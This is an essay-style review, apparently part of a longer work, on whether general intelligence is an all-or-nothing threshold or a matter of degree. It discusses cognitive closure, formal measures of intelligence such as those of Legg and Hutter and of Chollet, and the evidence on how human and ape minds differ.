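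Ruthenis and a critic discussed stricter tests, such as training an AI on everything people knew up to a certain date and seeing whether it could make the discoveries that came next. Ruthenis doubted this would work. If the gap is short, the AI might succeed by combining known ideas. If the gap runs from 1940 to 2020, success would be impressive, but most humans would fail, and Ruthenis believes nearly all humans have general intelligence. The critic suggested removing a whole field from the training data, such as the theory of how hard problems are to compute, and then giving the AI the problems that led people to invent it. That is a better test of originality, but most people would fail it too. Ruthenis has described the threshold in more detail than DragonGod did, but there is still no agreed way to tell which side of it a particular mind is on.

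### How low is the bar?

Another critic in the same debate asked where exactly the sharp change was supposed to be, and considered three places.

The first was the architecture of the mind, meaning its basic parts and how they fit together. The critic agreed that architecture has a sharp threshold, which a system crosses when it combines a set of control rules with a memory that those rules can read and change. But the threshold is low enough that computers crossed it decades ago, and the critic thought that many animals have too, since they have working memories and learn flexibly from experience.

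The second was the algorithm, the general method by which a mind learns and plans. Programmers already have general methods, such as having a program learn a model of its surroundings and search it for a good plan. The most general is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable model of the world. No computer can run it exactly, and as far as the critic knew, approximations had brought much smaller improvements than other changes.

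The third was content: the concepts, skills and rules of thumb that a mind has collected. The critic thought this was where humans had moved far ahead of other animals. But people had built it up gradually, through language and culture, so there was no sharp change.

Ruthenis replied that language and culture depend on the planner, because an animal that could only use ideas learned from its own experience would gain nothing from hearing about other ideas and would have no reason to develop a language. The critic answered that animals learn by watching others, and that language models seem to have language without any special planner. Ruthenis did not accept that language models have language in the relevant sense. The exchange ended after Ruthenis suggested that they could get no further without mathematical models and experiments.

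The critic makes a strong case that computational universality doesn't explain human success, since ordinary computers had that property for decades without inventing anything. But the claim that many animals have crossed the threshold is too hasty. An animal is still a finite automaton, however flexibly it learns, unless it can extend its memory, as people do with paper. Even then, people invented writing only about five thousand years ago, and no one thinks their brains changed when they did. If the threshold is the ability to use external memory, people had it long before it made much difference. Finding out how much apes and humans differ will take experiments with both.

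### Truths that no human could grasp

If the threshold view is right, humans could come to understand any truth that another mind can understand. Some philosophers believe that humans could never understand some of these truths. The best known is Colin McGinn, who argued in 1989 that humans will never understand how the brain produces consciousness. He called this cognitive closure. A mind is closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to understand that theory, as a dog's mind is closed to the theory of electrons. McGinn later extended the claim to free will, the self, meaning and knowledge.

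McGinn thinks consciousness has a natural explanation that human minds can't find because of how they are built. Deutsch's dilemma leaves out this possibility. Martin Rees also raises it in his remark about the chimpanzee, but he doesn't name a particular subject that humans can't understand.

The linguist Noam Chomsky similarly distinguishes problems, which people have not solved but could, from mysteries, which they could never solve. He considers it a "truism" that humans have such limits, because the brain is a biological organ like any other. The psychologist Steven Pinker adds that natural selection tends not to produce abilities beyond what reproduction requires. Our ancestors did not need to understand the universe to have children, so it would be surprising if they had evolved brains that could. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argues, without relying on evolution, that any finite mind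 has some built-in structure that limits what it can represent. If he is right, there would also be subjects a superintelligence could never understand, though they might not be the same as ours.

McGinn also proposed a reason for human closure. He thinks people understand things by breaking them into simple parts and finding the laws by which the parts combine, and that consciousness can't be explained this way. This is more specific than saying that brains evolved, so evidence could count for or against it. But Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, call his proposal speculative and say it has little relation to current cognitive science.

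### Having a theory without grasping it

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, give three conditions for cognitive closure. First, the obstacle to understanding must lie in the mind. Our inability to observe anything beyond the edge of the visible universe doesn't qualify, because any other creature in our position would face the same limit. Second, the obstacle must be one of principle, not a shortage of time or money. Third, the closure must be complete, meaning that people could never arrive at the true theory.

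They argue that McGinn's evidence doesn't come close to this. He describes how the mind-body problem makes the head spin and how strange every proposed answer seems. That is evidence that people might find the true theory impossible to grasp intuitively, but they might still discover it, test it and use it. Having a true theory and grasping a theory are separate achievements, which gives four possible situations:

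| | People can grasp the theory | People cannot grasp the theory |
|---|---|---|
| **People can have the true theory** | The Earth goes round the Sun | Quantum mechanics, perhaps |
| **People cannot have the true theory** | They accept a false theory that makes sense to them | The true theory would baffle them even if someone handed it to them |

McGinn overlooks the top right of the table. Physicists use quantum mechanics to make extremely accurate predictions, although many of them say it makes no intuitive sense. Boudry and his co-authors give a simpler example, the tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. Mathematicians can prove that it has 16 corners, 32 edges and 24 square faces, but probably none of them can picture it as they would picture a cube.

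This is a good answer to McGinn, but it doesn't help Egan much. A civilisation with a true theory that nobody can grasp is like the man in the Chinese room, although physicists know what their symbols refer to and can connect one result with another, while the man knows nothing about his. Egan and DragonGod claimed that people could come to understand whatever another mind understands, but Vlerick and Boudry defend only the weaker claim that people could have a theory without grasping it.

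### Unaided and aided minds

The critics' other main argument is that closure claims are usually about a single unaided brain. Vlerick (2014) had already defended the general point in the title of his paper, *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*. Boudry and colleagues compare thinking with seeing. Nobody can see ultraviolet light with the naked eye, but it would be odd to say that humans are closed to it, because instruments can detect it. Likewise, no scientist can model the Earth's climate in their head, but scientists can do it with mathematics and computers. Finding the Higgs boson particle took thousands of people and a 27-kilometre accelerator. Probably no single physicist understands every detail of the discovery, but the physicists understand it collectively.

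Boudry and colleagues also imagine alien anthropologists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens might have noted that human brains evolved to deal with medium-sized objects at low speeds, and concluded that humans would never understand curved space-time. They would have been wrong, even though human biology has hardly changed since. People came to understand it by inventing mathematics and instruments and by pooling what they knew. Because people can combine these aids in endless new ways, Boudry and colleagues say that anyone who claims a subject is beyond human understanding must show that no combination would help, including those nobody has invented yet.

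Even intuitive understanding can improve. A student of quantum mechanics has to trust the calculations, while an expert can often sense that an answer is wrong before working out why. Metaphors also help, and people can build one on another. Newton explained the orbits of the planets by imagining a cannonball fired from a high mountain, and Ernest Rutherford later used those orbits to explain the atom.

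The story of the anthropologists is effective against anyone who argues that the brain's origin makes a particular subject closed to human understanding. It is much weaker evidence that no subject is closed. Curved space-time is on the list of examples because people came to understand it, and a truth that people never reach could not be on that list. Both sides also need proof, and nobody has shown that every truth is within reach of some combination of aids. Boudry and colleagues don't claim this, and they accept that inquiry might one day stop.

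They think science would be more likely to slow down gradually than to reach a point it could not pass. But a gradual slowdown can still stop anyone with limited resources. If each step in a subject took twice as much work as the one before, the sixty-first step would take more than a billion billion times as much work as the first. Humans could still reach every truth in that subject in principle, but a mind that needed only one per cent more work for each step would soon be far ahead of them.

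### What would count as evidence of closure?

Proving that humans cannot grasp a particular truth is awkward, because the proof seems to require grasping it. Boudry and colleagues point out that to prove this about consciousness, McGinn would need to know what consciousness is, how the human mind works and why the two do not fit together. But he says nobody can know what consciousness is. They quote the philosopher Daniel Dennett's remark that anyone who states a question and calls it unanswerable has given other people a topic to investigate.

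This argument isn't quite decisive, because mathematicians can prove that something is impossible without doing it. Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. But that result applies to every computer and, if minds are computations, to every mind. It isn't an example of something that another mind could understand and humans could not.

Quantum mechanics shows that bewilderment is poor evidence of closure. A long record of failure is also poor evidence. Mathematicians tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for more than 350 years before Andrew Wiles succeeded in the 1990s. DragonGod argued that if there were problems humans could not solve, people should at least be able to describe them, since human languages seem to be universal. A commenter replied that nobody could even state Fermat's Last Theorem in Pirahã, an Amazonian language that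 reportedly has no words for exact numbers. Pirahã speakers could borrow or invent the words, but until someone does, nothing in the language indicates that a theorem is missing.

A more promising approach is to look for another mind that can do what humans can't, since a person can test for an ability without having it. Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and a friend says one is red and the other green. The man hides the balls behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. The odds against guessing correctly twenty times in a row are about a million to one, so if the friend does it, the man has excellent evidence of a difference he can't see. But he could also detect that difference with an instrument, so he has found a limit on his unaided sight, not on what he can know.

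Ruthenis used a version of this test to argue that humans are fully general. If they weren't, Ruthenis would expect to see animals such as octopuses doing things that clearly benefited them for reasons people could never work out. Instead, people always seem able to work out what an animal is doing and why it succeeds. But as another commenter replied, this only shows that humans are smarter than octopuses, not that they are at the top.

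Machines are better subjects for the test. One commenter gave the example of Go, where sometimes the only good explanation of why one move is better than another is that the program AlphaGo rates it higher. AlphaGo's victories show that its choices are good, but the reasons for them may be too complicated for anyone to follow. This still does not establish closure, since someone might find a simpler explanation, and researchers have begun trying to teach people concepts taken from game-playing programs.

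The results of that kind of teaching could at least separate slow learning from no learning. Another commenter suggested comparing minds by their learning curves, which plot performance against the time or computing power used for learning. If human performance keeps rising with more lessons and better tools, however slowly, the subject is open to humans, and the slope shows how much they improve for each additional unit of time or computing power. If performance stays flat for many students, with many teachers and every available aid, while another mind keeps improving, that would be the best evidence of closure anyone could expect to get. But it would only be evidence about the teaching methods tried so far, and one student passing the exam would overturn it.

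## Is general intelligence all-or-nothing or a matter of degree?

Researchers have no agreed way to tell which side of Ruthenis's threshold a mind is on. That would be less surprising if general intelligence came in degrees, with no threshold to find. The best-known attempts to define intelligence precisely all produce a score, although their authors disagree about what to measure and how much more intelligent than humans a mind could be.

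### A score for every possible agent

The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, compared nearly twenty definitions from psychology. They concluded that intelligence is essentially "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, meaning any rule that looks at everything that has happened so far and picks the next action.
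- μ is an environment, such as a game of chess, which answers each action with something to observe and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward is never more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

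Simple environments count for more because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is the best bet. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 to come next, although a more complicated rule also fits them and gives 58 as the next number. In the formula, each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about a thousandth, and one that takes 20 bits about a millionth.

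Every agent therefore gets a score. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because it is useless outside chess and chess takes many bits to describe. A simple program that remembers which action has brought the most reward after each observation scores higher, since it can learn a little almost anywhere. But it fails when it is rewarded only for doing the opposite of its last action, because it keeps no record of that action. A program that remembers its last two actions can learn this, and one that also looks two steps ahead does better still. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run exactly, has the highest possible score. Legg and Hutter did not know how humans would rank. They suggested that people might not score especially high, because much of the brain is specialised for handling the human senses.

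A defender of the threshold view could pick a score and call everything above it general intelligence, but the formula gives no basis for choosing one cut-off over another. The formula also leaves out processing speed. The agent and the environment take turns, so an agent that takes a century over each move scores the same as one that takes a second. Even so, Legg and Hutter did not think eventual success was enough. They pointed out that a mind might eventually solve a problem just by trying a vast number of possible answers, which need not take much intelligence. The same objection applies to DragonGod's universal learner, which only has to learn a subject "eventually".

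The formula is hard to use because no program can compute K(μ) for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) therefore worked on a version usable as a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. The ranking of agents can also depend on the programming language used to measure K(μ). *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link that *Universal Intelligence* makes between intelligence and good decisions but rejects its use of Occam's razor in the weighting.

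### Learning efficiency and its upper limit

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. He argues against measuring skill itself, because a designer can raise it to any level with built-in knowledge or practice. A program that stored the best move for every chess position would play perfectly without having learned anything. Chollet's measure covers a chosen range of tasks and accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks differ from that experience. If two beginners know equally little about chess, and one reaches a given standard after a hundred games and the other after a thousand, the first is ten times as efficient on that task.

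Learning efficiency is also a matter of degree. One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a paper written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is the whole of intelligence.

In a 2026 post, Chollet added that this efficiency has an upper limit, calling intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compared progress to making a ball rounder, which matters less as the ball approaches a perfect sphere. Alex Towell quotes the post and argues against it in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. According to Towell, Chollet thinks humans are already close to the limit. Chollet treats speed, memory and recall as separate advantages, which he says people can mostly get from tools.

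A guessing game shows why such a limit could exist. Suppose someone picks a whole number from 1 to 1,000 and answers only yes-or-no questions about it. A child who halves the range with each question will never need more than ten to find the number, and even a superintelligence could not guarantee finding it in fewer.

Most learning is not like this game, though, and the evidence that humans are near the limit is weak. Towell mentions that people score about 85% on ARC, a set of puzzles that Chollet designed to test learning from a few examples, but results on puzzles that people find easy cannot show how much better another mind might do on harder ones.

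Towell also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method beats the others on average over all possible problems. He concludes that humans are near the optimum only for the kinds of problems our ancestors faced. The theorem doesn't remove the limit, because almost all the problems in that average have no pattern to learn. Once someone decides which problems matter and how much, as Legg and Hutter did, there is a best possible learner, though how close humans are to it depends on that decision.

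If Chollet is right, there is little room above humans in learning efficiency, which supports part of the threshold view even though his measure is graded. Suppose people learn 80% as much from each experience as a perfect learner would. With the same experience, the perfect learner would learn only a quarter more. But a mind no more efficient than a person could learn far more if it got through a thousand times as much experience and remembered it, so the practical gap could still be large.

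### Ten abilities and one total

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, include memory and speed in general intelligence, whereas Chollet sets them aside. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they use the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together. One version of the theory lists sixteen broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory abilities and drew up ten for machines from the rest. Each of the ten is worth 10%, and a total of 100% counts as AGI.

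| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

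Both models are old by now, so their scores don't show how the best current AI would do. They are more useful for illustrating how the definition works. Four of the ten abilities concern memory or speed, which DragonGod's post had treated as "merely quantitative". GPT-5 got 11 of the 40 percentage points for those four, and 46 of the 60 for the other six. It got nothing for long-term storage because it could not reliably keep what it learned. One sample task for that ability is to summarise the ending of a novel draft that the user showed the model the day before.

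The scale stops at the level of a highly proficient adult. GPT-5 got full marks for reading speed, and it would have got the same marks if it had read a thousand times faster. This definition therefore cannot measure how far a system exceeds humans.

The total also depends on how one combines the parts. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates the scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies the parts together, so one very low score pulls down the total. On general knowledge, GPT-4 had full marks in four areas and zero in the fifth, culture. The ordinary average is 80 out of 100, but the geometric version is 6.3. (A true geometric mean would be zero, so the calculation apparently replaces zeros with a tiny positive number.) Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn against relying on the total. Their example is an AI that scores 90% overall but in effect has amnesia, because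 it cannot store anything in long-term memory.

### Clear cases without a clear line

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that AGI had already arrived. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them as saying that there is no "bright line" test for general intelligence and that any exact threshold is "inevitably arbitrary". They think we can still recognise clear cases, just as we can call a man bald without knowing exactly how many hairs would make him not bald. It is clear, for example, that humans have general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't.

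Chen and his co-authors sort the evidence into three tiers. As Erika Johnson of UC San Diego describes them, the lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation, and the next requires expert work such as solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few humans make. The four argue that current language models meet the first two tiers, and that nobody demands more than this of a person.

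Hendrycks and colleagues reached a different verdict on GPT-5 mainly because they set a different standard. As *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out, their standard requires a system to match an educated adult across the whole range of abilities. Chen and his co-authors require neither that nor efficient learning. They argue that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level is just as good as one who took a year. Chollet disagrees, because he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns.

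In the comments on Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that a large enough table of stored replies could handle any conversation without being intelligent. In his view, we infer intelligence from other people's behaviour partly because we know they produce that behaviour in much the same way we do. This is a serious objection to any definition based only on results, including Legg and Hutter's. But it doesn't show that current models work like such a table, which would have to be larger than the visible universe.

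Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that general intelligence is a matter of degree along a huge number of dimensions, because there are so many possible goals and environments. Reducing it to one number requires deciding how much each goal and environment counts, and different weights could be equally justified. They expect AI to be "strange", with superhuman ability in some areas and surprising failures in others. So a high score on an IQ test is weak evidence that an AI is good at anything else, even if it is reasonable evidence in a person.

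This is a good reason to distrust any claim that an AI is at, say, 57% of the human level, but it doesn't rule out a mind far above ours. If one mind is better at arithmetic and another at vision, their ranking depends on how much weight each skill gets. But a third mind that beats them both at everything ranks first under any weighting.

The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that warns against building superintelligence, takes a similar position. *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?* answers no, but adds that humans are far ahead of chimpanzees and that AI could get equally far ahead of humans. Another page, *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, states that generality "isn't all-or-nothing". Deep Blue could play only chess, while a later algorithm developed from the Go program AlphaGo could play Go, chess and Atari games, but couldn't go to the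 shop for milk.

The site suggests judging generality by how much something can learn. Suppose one newcomer to a town memorises the route to each shop, while another studies a map. The first may be quicker on familiar routes, but the second can also find a way round a traffic jam. However, according to the site, nobody has a mature formal theory of what makes one kind of learning more general than another.

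### Are humans general at all?

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) reject the assumption, shared by everyone so far, that humans are a clear case of general intelligence. They argue that evolution made people good at the tasks that mattered for survival, and that people mistake this range for generality because they can't see the tasks outside it. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, who is perhaps the best human chess player ever but loses to any good chess program, and such programs are not hard to write. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that humans are bad at chess.

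Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, co-wrote the paper, and the claim had already led to a public dispute. In 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that the claim confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis argued that the brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine, because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that this similarity is far from obvious, and that even if it holds, people's limited time, memory and attention let them handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

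Both sides could be right, because they are mostly answering different questions. Hassabis is talking about what a brain could do in principle, while LeCun and his co-authors are talking about what it can do in practice.

The argument about a tiny fraction is weaker than it sounds. Ten yes-or-no features can describe 1,024 possible kinds of animal, and the number of ways to sort these into two groups has 309 digits. But almost none of those ways follows a rule much shorter than a full list of which kinds go in which group, so no mind could learn them from a sample. Failing at such problems does not make humans specialised. Carlsen is a better example because chess has patterns, and a machine can use them far better than he can in the time a game allows.

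Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with an AI that can learn to outperform people at anything important they do, and that can also do useful things they cannot. They would judge it by how quickly it learns new tasks and how wide a range it can learn, both of which are matters of degree.

### Where would the line run among people?

If general intelligence is a yes-or-no property, each person either has it or lacks it. If only some people could ever learn quantum theory, there should be two people who are almost alike except that one could learn it and the other never could. The smooth bell curve of IQ scores does not settle whether such a sharp division exists, because test designers scale the scores to form a bell curve.

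Deutsch avoids this problem by placing almost everyone above the line. In his interview with Patel, he said that some people have such severe brain damage that they can't do even what an ape can, and that their limits are in the hardware. He thinks people without such damage differ in what they know and want. He gave the example of Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it. By contrast, some of Deutsch's relatives had to emigrate and quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak.

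Patel wasn't convinced. He asked why people who do badly on literacy tests would also choose lower-paid jobs and lower test scores, a pattern one would expect if they were less able. Deutsch replied that this assumes we know which jobs are cognitively demanding. If a culture required Mandarin for most tasks, Hall would be stuck with the simple ones, and people would wrongly blame his brain. Deutsch also suggested an explanation for the similar IQ scores of identical twins raised apart. Parents might unknowingly respond to some trait the twins share, and how they treat a child at around age four might then affect the child's IQ.

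That is possible, but Deutsch can explain almost any failure this way. The language example also supports his view less than it seems to. We know nearly everyone can learn a language because nearly every child does, but there is no comparable evidence that nearly everyone can learn quantum theory.

A long experiment could provide some evidence. Researchers could pay a large and varied group of adults to study quantum theory for ten years with good teachers, and test them every few months. If Deutsch is right, nearly all of them should keep improving, though at different rates. If general intelligence is all-or-nothing but only some people have it, those people should keep improving while the others stop early. If it is a matter of degree, people should level off at many different points. Deutsch could say that those who levelled off had lost interest, so the researchers would also need to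 measure effort.

Deutsch has been more definite about what would convince him that an AI is over the line. In a public conversation in 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked him to imagine a future model that had worked out a theory of quantum gravity and could explain how it had done so and why it had chosen that problem. Deutsch agreed that this would be enough. The explanation matters because he thinks the ability to create explanations is what puts a mind over the line. This test might identify an AI that is far over the line, but it cannot show where the line is. No physicist has yet produced an accepted theory of quantum gravity, so an AI could fail the test and still be as general as any human.

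### A threshold that a mind can cross gradually

The critic who debated Ruthenis accepted that universality is a yes-or-no property, but expected a mind to acquire it through gradual changes. Similarly, water either boils or doesn't, although its temperature rises gradually.

A simple model shows how this might work for ideas. Suppose that each new idea lets a mind work out r further ideas on average. If r is 0.9, one idea leads to a chain of about ten. If r is 0.99, the chain contains about a hundred. Once r is more than 1, the chain can grow without limit. A gradual increase in r can therefore cause a yes-or-no change in whether the chain has a limit.

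After a hundred rounds, a mind with an r of 0.999 is producing about 0.9 new ideas per round for each idea it started with, and one with an r of 1.001 is producing about 1.1. These two are on opposite sides of the threshold, but they have achieved almost the same amount. A mind with an r of 1.1 is on the same side as the second mind, but it is producing nearly 14,000. If real minds are anything like this, the threshold exists and humans may be over it, but the differences above it matter far more than crossing it.

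Ruthenis also thought that crossing the threshold would let a mind build one new concept on another by thinking alone, instead of having to wait for trial and error to correct its rules of thumb. Ruthenis argued that this could be much faster than doing experiments, because existing data may already contain the answers to many open questions. AI programs have predicted protein folding better than any method people had devised by hand, which suggests that the data were sufficient but people had not made full use of them.

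The critic agreed that such a feedback loop could begin at the threshold, but noted that others would already be running. For example, AI helps researchers build better AI, which then helps them more. The critic saw no reason to expect the new loop to be much stronger than these. If it were, progress would speed up at the threshold, but abilities would not suddenly leap. The critic thought it plausible that the language models of the time were already capable of universality, without anyone having noticed a jump.

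## Did humans pass apes by crossing a threshold or by having more capacity?

Ruthenis and the critic disagreed about how much a mind gains by crossing a threshold. Both sides of the wider argument rely on the gap in power between humans and other apes, because it is the only large one that anyone can study. The human and chimpanzee lineages separated about six million years ago. Humans have since gone to the Moon, and chimpanzees now depend on people leaving them enough forest to survive. Researchers disagree about whether humans have more capacity, a new kind of thinking or a better way of learning from one another.

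### More of the same brain

In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024), the psychologists Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi argue that humans are more intelligent than apes because they process more information. They define information capacity as the amount of information per unit of time that a mind can store and pass between its parts, such as memory, attention and learning. They reject "silver bullet" theories, which credit human success to one special ability, such as grammar or inferring what other people think. If one of those theories were right, humans should do no better than apes at tasks that don't need the special ability, but they usually do much better.

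In one such task, an animal sees three wooden objects and finds food by tipping over the odd one out. Chimpanzees took 2,208 trials to reach 90% accuracy and monkeys took 3,508, while cats and raccoons were still guessing after 4,800. Children aged three to five needed about 200 trials, and six-year-olds about 100. Evolution is very unlikely to have prepared any of these species for this specific task, so the result suggests a general difference in learning speed. But children of that age already know words like "different", which may have helped.

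Memory shows a similar pattern. People can learn to recognise more than 2,500 new pictures in about five hours, whereas baboons took three to five years to learn 3,500 to 5,000. In another experiment, monkeys forgot what they had just seen about three times as fast as humans, and pigeons about three times as fast as monkeys.

Cantlon and Piantadosi use the sequence ABAB to explain how a difference in amount could produce abilities that look new in kind. A learner who can hold four items can notice that AB repeats and predict what comes next. A learner who can hold only three sees at most ABA, which doesn't reveal the repetition. They checked this with a computer model that searched for the shortest program that would produce each sequence. For very short sequences, no program was shorter than the sequence itself, so even a perfect learner could only memorise it. The model began to detect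 patterns once it could use more than about four or five items. Analogies such as "dog is to wolf as cat is to cougar" also involve four items, as do the simplest nested structures in grammar.

They support this with a theorem about computers. If a machine's memory grows more slowly than log(log n) as its input length n increases, it can do only what a finite automaton can do, so it cannot check whether brackets match when they may be nested to any depth. With somewhat more memory, it can. A machine can therefore cross a real threshold just by getting more memory. However, the theorem concerns memory that grows with the input, and a person's brain does not grow with the length of the sentence they are reading. The theorem shows that such thresholds are possible, but not that humans crossed one.

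### Counting neurons

The biological evidence for the capacity theory comes largely from the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who helped develop a method of dissolving brain tissue into a uniform liquid and counting the cell nuclei in a sample. According to *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, of which 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex, the outer layer that handles most perception, planning and language. *The elephant brain in numbers*, by Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues, estimates that gorillas and orangutans have about 9 billion cortical neurons and chimpanzees about 8 billion, compared with 1 to 3 billion for macaques and baboons.

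The number of neurons in the cortex matches most people's ranking of humans, chimpanzees and elephants by intelligence much better than brain size does. An elephant's brain is about three times as heavy as ours and has about three times as many neurons, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which is best known for coordinating movement. Its cortex has only 5.6 billion neurons, fewer than a chimpanzee's.

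Herculano-Houzel found nothing else unusual about the human brain. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that it has the proportions expected of a primate brain with that many neurons. This is some evidence against the idea that humans have a special organ for general intelligence, though a count of cells would not reveal a small change in wiring.

Neuron counts also don't easily explain the size of the gap. Humans have only about twice as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees, and people differ from one another by about as much. In each of three studies that *The uniqueness of the human brain* describes, the person with the most cortical neurons had at least twice as many as the person with the fewest. Some of that spread may be measurement error, but if even part of it is real, doubling the number of neurons cannot be enough by itself to turn a chimpanzee's mind into a human one.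 Whales are another difficulty, because researchers using a different counting method estimated in 2014 that the long-finned pilot whale has 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than twice the human figure.

Cantlon and Piantadosi make no claim about differences between people. They think the density of neurons matters as well as the number, which lets them explain why crows and ravens, whose small brains are densely packed with neurons, do about as well as monkeys on many tests. But they admit that nobody yet has a good way to measure information capacity directly, so it is too easy to attribute any difference between two species to capacity after the fact.

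### Ayumu and the students

The performance of a chimpanzee called Ayumu seems at first to contradict the idea that humans can hold more in mind than chimpanzees. In *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (2007), Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa report teaching three young chimpanzees and their mothers to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. In the hardest test, five numerals such as 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9 appeared in scattered positions for 210 milliseconds, too short a time to look around the screen, before white squares covered them. The subject then had to touch the squares in the order of the hidden numerals. Touching them at random would produce the right order once in 120 attempts on average.

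Ayumu succeeded about 79% of the time, and did almost as well at 210 milliseconds as at 650. Nine university students did worse as the time got shorter, and at 210 milliseconds none of them came close to his score. Inoue and Matsuzawa concluded that young chimpanzees have a better working memory for numerals than human adults, and compared this memory to eidetic imagery, the ability of some children to keep a detailed image of a scene they can no longer see.

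But Ayumu had practised for many sessions, and each student had only one session of 50 trials. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, Silberberg and Kearns (2009) trained two people who became as accurate as Ayumu. In *Do young chimpanzees have extraordinary working memory?*, Cook and Wilson (2010) trained two students who reached 93% and 97% accuracy, considerably better than Ayumu. Results from two people are enough to show that humans can do this, but not how many can.

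These experiments show that practice can matter more than species on a narrow memory task, so a fair comparison has to give both species the same training. They also show that a chimpanzee can briefly hold several items in a form it can act on, but not that its working memory is generally as good as ours. The task requires very little manipulation of those items, because the order of the numerals is already in long-term memory and the white squares show where to touch. According to *Symbolic representation of number in chimpanzees* (2009), chimpanzees did worse than humans on other tasks, including imitation and matching what they perceived across different senses.

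In *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, Read, Manrique and Walker (2022) estimate that a chimpanzee can hold about two items in working memory, give or take one, compared with the traditional figure of seven, give or take two, for humans. Some of their evidence comes from wild chimpanzees at Bossou in Guinea, who crack nuts by placing them on a loose stone and hitting them with another, which involves keeping track of an anvil, a nut and a hammer. About a quarter of the chimpanzees never learn to do this, though they see others do it every day. Some put the nut on the anvil but hit it with a fist, while others hit the nut with a stone but leave the nut on the ground. In the Taï forest in Côte d'Ivoire, where chimpanzees use tree roots as anvils, all of them learn. Read and colleagues suggest that this is because a root is always there, so a chimpanzee has only two objects to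 remember.

This explanation is ingenious, but the two populations may differ in other ways. The estimate is also hard to reconcile with Ayumu's recall of five numerals, unless he remembered the whole screen as one picture. Many psychologists now think that people can hold only about four items without memory tricks such as rehearsal, which would make the human advantage much smaller than seven to two.

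### Reasoning about relations

Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argue in *Darwin's mistake* that humans have a new kind of thinking. Charles Darwin had written that human and animal minds differ in degree, not in kind. Penn and colleagues accept that humans are biologically continuous with other animals, but argue that this hides a deep discontinuity between their minds. They think humans are much better than other animals at reasoning about the relations between things, as distinct from the things themselves.

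In a common test, the subject sees a pair of identical shapes, AA, and must choose whether BB or CD matches it better. Neither option contains an A, so BB is the better match only because its two shapes are also the same as each other. Most animals find this very hard, and so do young children.

This explanation is the closest of the three to the threshold view. Penn and colleagues compare human thought to a physical symbol system, the computer scientist Allen Newell's term for a machine that can build and transform symbolic expressions of any kind. Newell treated such systems as computationally universal. But *Darwin's mistake* describes a discontinuity in how closely humans and other animals approximate such a system, so another mind might approximate it more closely than humans do.

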